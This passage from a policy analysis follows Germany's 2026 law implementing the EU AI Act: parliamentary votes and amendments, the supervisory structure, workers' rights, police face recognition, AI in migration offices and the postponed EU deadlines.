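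Jonas Botta of the German Research Institute for Public Administration, who also appeared at the hearing, had examined in a 2025 article whether EU law permits such a register. According to Sombetzki, Botta argues that the Bundestag may pursue aims that do not run counter to the single market, including openness in public administration. The national rule would conflict with EU law only if it hindered trade in goods and services or made the Act's own transparency duties harder to fulfil. A register of what authorities use does neither, and could even help them comply with the Act. Sombetzki adds that the Netherlands already has a register, and that the EU would have had to state expressly that its database replaces national ones if that were the intention.

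The argument is convincing despite the Act's strict first recital, because a duty to disclose a system does not stop anyone from using it. The duty could affect trade indirectly, because an authority would have to get some information, such as energy use, from its supplier. That burden would be small and would fall on German and foreign suppliers alike.

The register would still be gold-plating, but the state would impose it on itself, so the usual objection about costs for German companies hardly applies.

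### The parties in committee

The digital committee concluded its work on 10 June. The CDU/CSU and SPD coalition presented amendments and a resolution, and the Greens presented their own 21-point resolution.

| Vote in the digital committee | CDU/CSU and SPD | AfD | Greens | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's amendments | For | Against | Abstained | For |
| Bill as amended | For | Against | Against | Abstained |
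| Coalition's resolution | For | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Greens' resolution | Against | Against | For | For |

The CDU/CSU praised the bill for using existing authorities instead of creating new bureaucracy. The SPD emphasised parliament's improvements, particularly the earlier evaluation and the regular involvement of civil society and researchers. According to the Bundestag report, the SPD also said that authorities and companies had tested the law in practice, which revealed coordination problems.

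The AfD opposed the bill as bloated bureaucracy. It objected to the cost, the new posts and the division of responsibility among six federal authorities and the 16 Länder. The AI Act made some of the cost unavoidable. Bitkom made a similar criticism of the divided responsibility but wanted the law to pass.

The Greens considered the supervision too weak, too poorly funded and not independent enough. They also complained that the coalition had introduced its amendments at short notice and adopted too little of the experts' advice. The Left welcomed the supervisory structures as overdue but abstained on the bill because it doubted the independence of the chamber for sensitive areas.

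Many of the Greens' 21 points concern enforcement, such as more staff, deadlines for complaints and systematic analysis of those complaints. Others would have added to EU law, including an advisory board, a compulsory public register of AI in the federal administration, and a ban on training AI with personal data that the state collects in exercising its official powers. Even if the motion had passed, it would only have called for these measures, because a resolution does not change the law.

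### What the coalition changed

Consumers gained two improvements. The complaint system must again be easily accessible and user-friendly, and this requirement is now in the text of the law. The official reasoning also states that supervisors enforce the right to an explanation under Article 86, a clarification Blinn had asked to have included there. The vzbv got less on forwarded complaints. According to the reasoning, the forwarding process should also be user-friendly, but the law does not require the Bundesnetzagentur to remain the contact.

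The Bundesnetzagentur must also publish on its website which authority is responsible for what, as the business associations Bitkom and DIHK had requested. The DIHK also secured a change for insurance brokers. The bill had assigned AI at financial firms outside BaFin's remit to the "competent" financial supervisor. For insurance brokers, some lawyers might have taken this to mean the chambers of commerce and local trade offices that license them. By the DIHK's count, at least 450 bodies could have become AI supervisors, some of them in municipalities with little more than 1,000 inhabitants. The amended law makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for these brokers instead.

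Parliament created a federal-state committee on AI instead of a lead authority. The supervisors discuss actual cases there, but their exchanges are not binding. The coordination centre may now recommend inspections on its own initiative, though these recommendations are not binding either. It can also offer training, including on AI systems that discriminate.

Parliament brought the first evaluation forward, as the BDI and DIHK had wanted. The government had planned to review the structure within three years. It must now do so within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again by the end of July 2029. In the second review, it must consider the views of companies, authorities, consumer organisations, employers, unions and civil society. The criteria for that review are effectiveness, friendliness to innovation and low bureaucracy, but not fundamental rights.

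The new register in section 20 has little in common with the one AlgorithmWatch wanted. It covers high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply, and is not public. The Bundesnetzagentur may pass entries only to other supervisors, the Commission and other bodies named in the Act. Adding the register was 1:1 implementation, because the AI Act requires it and the government's bill had left it out.

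Instead of setting up an advisory board, the Bundestag (2026) announced in its resolution that the digital committee would consult representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research every six months. It cited a need for "continuous, independent" expertise, which is close to the argument for a board. But these representatives advise members of parliament, not the supervisor, and have no fixed seats, office or right to information from the authorities.

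### From the Bundestag to the Bundesrat

On 11 June the Bundestag (2026) passed the bill with the amendments its committee had recommended. Bitkom (2026) called this good news for companies that develop or use AI, but warned that the real test was still to come. Susanne Dehmel of its management board repeated the demand for binding coordination, saying the Länder might otherwise produce 16 different interpretations.

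On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026), which represents the Länder, let the law pass even though parliament had met few of its objections from March. It decided not to call the mediation committee, where both chambers could have negotiated changes to the text.

| Demand | Main supporters | Enforcement or addition? | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause against stricter German interpretation | Bitkom, BDI | Guidance for enforcement | Not included |
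| Lead authority or "comply or explain" | Bitkom, KI Bundesverband | Organisation of enforcement | Federal-state committee without binding powers |
| Public overview of responsible authorities | Bitkom, DIHK | Enforcement | Included |
| Expert council for business | Bitkom, BDI | Addition, without duties for companies | Not included |
| Evaluation before three years | BDI, DIHK | Review of enforcement | After 18 months and again after three years |
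| User-friendly complaint system | vzbv, AlgorithmWatch | Enforcement | Wording restored |
| One contact after a complaint is forwarded | vzbv, AlgorithmWatch | Enforcement | No such duty; general statement in the reasoning |
| Supervision of the right to an explanation | vzbv | Enforcement | Confirmed in the official reasoning |
| AI Act in the injunctions statute | vzbv | Implementation of an EU directive | Not included |
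| Independent advisory board | vzbv, AlgorithmWatch, Greens | Addition, binding the state | Half-yearly consultations in the Bundestag committee, by resolution only |
| Public register of government AI | AlgorithmWatch, Greens | Addition, binding the state | Not included; non-public register for critical infrastructure |

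## Workplace rules, biometric surveillance and the law's first months

The KI-MIG gives workers no new rights and sets no limits on face recognition. These are the two areas in which the AI Act expressly lets member states be stricter than the EU, and Germany has left both to other laws.

If the Bundestag uses neither permission, workers get only the EU minimum, but live face recognition by the police stays banned, which is the strictest rule available. Strict 1:1 implementation would therefore have disappointed the unions but given digital-rights groups much of what they wanted on live recognition. A national law can allow exceptions to the ban, and in September 2026 the Bundestag allowed one for the federal police.

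### What the AI Act gives workers

Article 2(11) allows member states to pass laws that protect workers more than the Act does when employers use AI. Germany could, for example, forbid employers to rank staff by predicted performance. The clause also lets states promote collective agreements that go further than the Act. It does not cover how companies build and sell AI.

Without such a law, workers gain fairly little from the Act. An employer must inform the affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The trade union confederation DGB welcomed this duty in its *KI-Verordnung der EU* (May 2024), but expected it to add nothing to what works councils could already demand under German law. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights does not apply to most private employers. The Act's firmest protection for workers is a ban on AI that infers their emotions,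 with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

The DGB also objects to how systems are classified as high-risk under the Act. Software for hiring, promotion, allocating tasks or monitoring performance is listed as high-risk, but a provider can argue that its product poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares a human decision. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. In the DGB's view, the risk becomes clear only in the workplace. This is plausible, since one company may use a scheduling tool to plan shifts and another may use it to single out slow workers.

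### Works councils and the employers' reply

German employees can elect a works council, which already has a say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. On other matters, such as workplace planning, the employer often only has to inform and consult the council.

The DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (February 2026) proposes to make several of these consultation rights enforceable. Works councils could demand an agreement on how the company introduces AI, and would take part before it buys a system. A traffic-light scheme would separate harmless applications from those that need detailed rules. Every employer would also have to assess how a planned system affects jobs, health, training and discrimination. The DGB expected the implementation law to contain such rules, but the KI-MIG has none.

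Employers generally reply that existing co-determination law is enough. They have a good argument, because the Works Constitution Act has expressly mentioned AI since 2021. Employers must inform the works council about planned uses, and the council may call in an expert. The DGB itself praises how Bosch, IBM, Telekom and the city of Stuttgart introduced AI together with their staff under current law, but adds that these employers cooperated voluntarily and that few others have followed.

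The DGB's surveys support that last point, though they don't show that the law is the cause. The union IG BCE surveyed about 10,000 employees, and only a third knew of a works agreement on AI in their company. In ver.di's survey of more than 13,000 people in information and communications technology, 5% said they had substantial influence on how their employer introduced AI. Works councils may lack the necessary rights, or they may not be using those they have. Employees are also an unreliable source on works agreements, because 43% don't know whether their workplace has one on AI, according to the DGB.

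A stronger argument for new rules is that much AI enters companies without a decision by management. The DGB cites a survey of about 9,800 employees by the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Among those who had increased their use of AI, fewer than half said their employer had officially introduced the most important application. Existing rights cover this situation poorly. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see the data and so could not use it to monitor them.

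Stronger works councils would not help the many workplaces that have none. A compulsory impact assessment or a law on employee data would matter more there.

### The missing employee data law

The DGB wants such a law to prohibit most monitoring of performance and behaviour, especially if it is secret or has no specific reason. The law would ban AI forecasts of an employee's performance altogether and prevent employers from using unlawfully collected data against workers in court.

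Germany has only a general clause on employee data, and a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice on a nearly identical rule in Hesse cast doubt on it. In October 2024 the labour and interior ministries drafted a full employee data act, but the coalition collapsed a month later and the draft never reached the Bundestag. In February 2026 the DGB was still asking for such an act.

Germany could have closed this gap years ago without risking a conflict with the AI Act, because a clause in the GDPR allows national rules on employee data.

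### Three kinds of face recognition

The AI Act treats three police uses of face recognition differently.

| Practice | EU rule | Choice left to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Live recognition in public places | Banned, except to find certain victims and missing people, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes | Allow all, some or none of the exceptions (Article 5) |
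| Searching recorded footage for a suspect | Allowed as a high-risk use, with approval by a court or authority in most cases and only in connection with a specific crime | Stricter rules (Article 26(10)) |
| Building a face database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or surveillance cameras | Banned | None |

Digital-rights groups wanted Germany to use the first two choices to restrict the police. The Humanistische Union's open letter to members of the Bundestag, *Menschenrechte schützen, biometrische Fernidentifizierung verbieten*, argued that the EU exceptions are so broad that they encourage states to expand surveillance. It added that people who constantly feel watched use their freedoms less, and that a future government could abuse the cameras and software. The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, has also campaigned for years against face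 recognition in public spaces.

The Left took up the demand in the Bundestag motion *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*. It criticised the Act for allowing live searches for people merely suspected of a crime, and for lacking a clear ban on searching recordings and the internet. Another motion would have extended a ban to private companies. The limits on live recognition in Article 5 apply only to law enforcement, so a ban on private use would need another legal basis. The GDPR probably provides one, since it lets member states add conditions for processing biometric data.

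### Live recognition by the federal police

By contrast, the Bundestag's interior committee added two powers to a government bill modernising the law on the federal police, who guard borders, railway stations and airports. In the committee's text, published by the Bundestag, section 31a covers automated detection of dangers and section 31b covers live biometric recognition.

Under the first power, software may search video for weapons or conspicuous movements. This does not identify anyone, so the EU limits on live identification don't cover it. The second power allows software to identify people. According to *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, a page by the parliamentary vote tracker abgeordnetenwatch, the police may use it under narrow conditions, for example to avert an urgent danger to someone's life or to find certain missing people. They generally need a judge's order.

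The bill needed a majority of all members, at least 316 votes. On 10 July nobody established whether it had reached that number, so the Bundestag had to repeat the final vote. On 25 September it passed the bill by 322 votes to 134, with 118 abstentions. The Greens, the Left and three AfD members voted against. The Bundesrat approved it the same day, Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported.

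Supporters of live recognition argue that the state must be able to find a person quickly when lives are at risk or an attack is imminent. This argument is most convincing when the police know whom they are looking for and have little time, as with an abducted child. Narrow conditions limit whom the police may search for, but to find one person in a station, the software still has to scan the face of everyone who walks past. Stricter conditions would therefore not satisfy opponents, who object to the system itself.

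States that use the exception must also write detailed safeguards into national law, and these can be inadequate. Hesse already allows live recognition, and its police use it in Frankfurt. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), a court filing by a civil-liberties organisation, argues that Hesse's police law lacks sufficiently detailed rules on human oversight and reporting, and that its emergency procedure does not meet EU requirements. Some of the plaintiffs sit on the board of an advice centre and fear that the cameras will deter clients.

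Courts will probably have to answer such questions for the federal police too, because the independent chamber in the Bundesnetzagentur may not review individual orders.

### Searching the internet for a face

A separate package of bills would let the federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) compare a photo with publicly available images from the internet, and let the migration office BAMF identify asylum seekers in the same way. It would also let software search large police databases for connections between people, places and crimes. In its reasoning, published by the Bundestag, the government says the database analysis is necessary for complex investigations into terrorism and organised crime, and the internet comparison is necessary to identify and locate people.

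The previous government tried something similar after several attacks in 2024, but the attempt failed in the Bundesrat. Schindler (2024), a legal scholar at the University of Kassel, described comparing faces and voices with internet data as a considerable intrusion into fundamental rights. The present coalition presented its own version in April 2026. By the first reading in July, more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against it (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*).

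The main legal problem is the EU ban on building face databases through indiscriminate collection. To find a match on the internet, software needs something to compare the photo with. An expert opinion for AlgorithmWatch and the Bundestag research paper *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026) both concluded that such a search is impossible without a database of this kind, according to Köver's report from a hearing on 21 September, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026).

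The BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, suggested that the police could get around the ban by using an outside provider such as PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, instead of collecting the images themselves. The Act's wording gives this reading some support, because an officer who submits one photo to a search engine does not build a database. But Köver objects that the provider's own collection breaks the Act. If so, the police would depend on a service that the German authorities are supposed to stop, and it is hard to believe that EU lawmakers intended this.

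A clearer power in German law would not solve the problem, because the EU ban takes precedence. This dispute is therefore about whether Germany would fall below the EU minimum, not about gold-plating.

The bills also face constitutional objections. Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, told the committee that the safeguards were inadequate. The government relies on earlier rulings about video surveillance and number-plate scanning, which Löffelmann considers inapplicable to face searches. He was even more worried about the data analysis, which he called probably the most powerful instrument lawmakers had considered in 25 years. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP defended the bills, arguing that they separate public data from private communication and allow access to sensitive data only for a specific reason. Those limits address the fear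 of arbitrary searches, but people whose pictures are online would still be in the database even if nobody suspected them. Apart from the police representatives, almost all of the eight experts wanted changes, and some wanted the new powers dropped.

### AI in asylum and visa cases

The government also wants more AI in migration offices. In late July 2026 it agreed on a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), which the Bundestag was still debating on 26 November. The government argues that applications have risen for years and that many offices lack the staff to decide them in a reasonable time.

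Köver and Biselli (2026), in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, describe three new powers:

- Authorities could use applicants' personal data to develop, train and test AI. With safeguards, this includes data on religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation.
- Software could analyse past cases for patterns that might speed up or improve later decisions.
- If officials doubt what an applicant has said, they could automatically compare it with public information on the internet.

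The first power covers systems closely tied to the decision itself. In the government's example, a system learns when an authority should grant asylum, which statements meet the conditions and how to check the evidence. People often flee because of their religion, politics or sexuality, so asylum files contain many sensitive details. A system trained without these details would miss the central facts of many cases, but using them exposes people who had no real choice about disclosing them.

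One of the government's sample questions for the analysis of past cases is whether authorities reject people with certain characteristics particularly often. The answer could reveal discrimination, but it could also lead officials to treat similar applicants with suspicion from the start. Köver and Biselli suspect that the aim is to sort easy applications from those that need a closer look. The effect depends on who sees the results and what they are allowed to do with them.

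In *Lieber schlecht als recht*, legal scholars Priebe and Känner (2026) accept that the offices are overloaded but argue that the bill does not meet its stated aim of creating a legally secure framework that complies with data protection law.

Many of these systems would be high-risk under the AI Act, so the authorities would eventually have to ensure human oversight and good data. But the EU has postponed these duties. Authorities that introduce a system before the new deadline may have until August 2030 to comply, because the Act gives public bodies until then to update older systems.

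### The postponed deadlines

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU amendment, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, policing and migration. For AI in regulated products such as machines, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Business associations had asked for more time because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The DGB shared part of this complaint. Its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission* (March 2026) criticised the Commission for not having published the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. But the DGB wanted clearer rules soon and opposed an open-ended delay. The Commission had proposed making the rules' start date depend on its own later decision that enough standards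 and guidance existed. The DGB's fear of indefinite delay was somewhat exaggerated, since the proposal also set latest possible dates, which the final amendment made fixed.

The DGB also objected to easier rules for companies with up to 750 employees. It argued that workers and consumers need the same protection whatever the company's size, and that exemptions distort competition. The Commission also proposed that providers should no longer have to register a listed product if they decide it is not high-risk. The DGB warned that authorities could then not see how often companies exempt themselves. This objection is serious in Germany because the Bundesnetzagentur has few staff to look for such cases.

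The delay also postpones protections rarely mentioned in the debate about costs for companies. The Act does not yet require employers to inform staff about high-risk AI, although German co-determination law still applies. The EU conditions for police searches of recorded footage are also on hold. The bans in Article 5, including those on emotion recognition at work and indiscriminately compiled face databases, have applied since February 2025.

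### The Bundesnetzagentur starts work

The Bundesnetzagentur took up its new role, which includes handling complaints, on 29 July 2026, as Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reported. In its *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, which represents testing organisations, welcomed the single federal supervisor and called for a rapid build-up of effective market surveillance.

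For now the agency has a much smaller job than parliament planned for. It can act against banned practices and, since 2 August, against companies that break transparency duties. A rejected job applicant can complain, but the hiring software does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The agency has until December 2027 to recruit specialists and agree on common interpretations with the Länder. Because its job is still limited, a quiet first year would not show that 43 posts are enough.

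The delay also weakens the early evaluation that business associations had won in parliament. It is due less than two months after the duties for AI in hiring, credit and policing begin. The government will be able to examine how the authorities divided their work, but it will have hardly any high-risk cases to judge them by. Only the second evaluation, in 2029, will cover more than a year of such cases.
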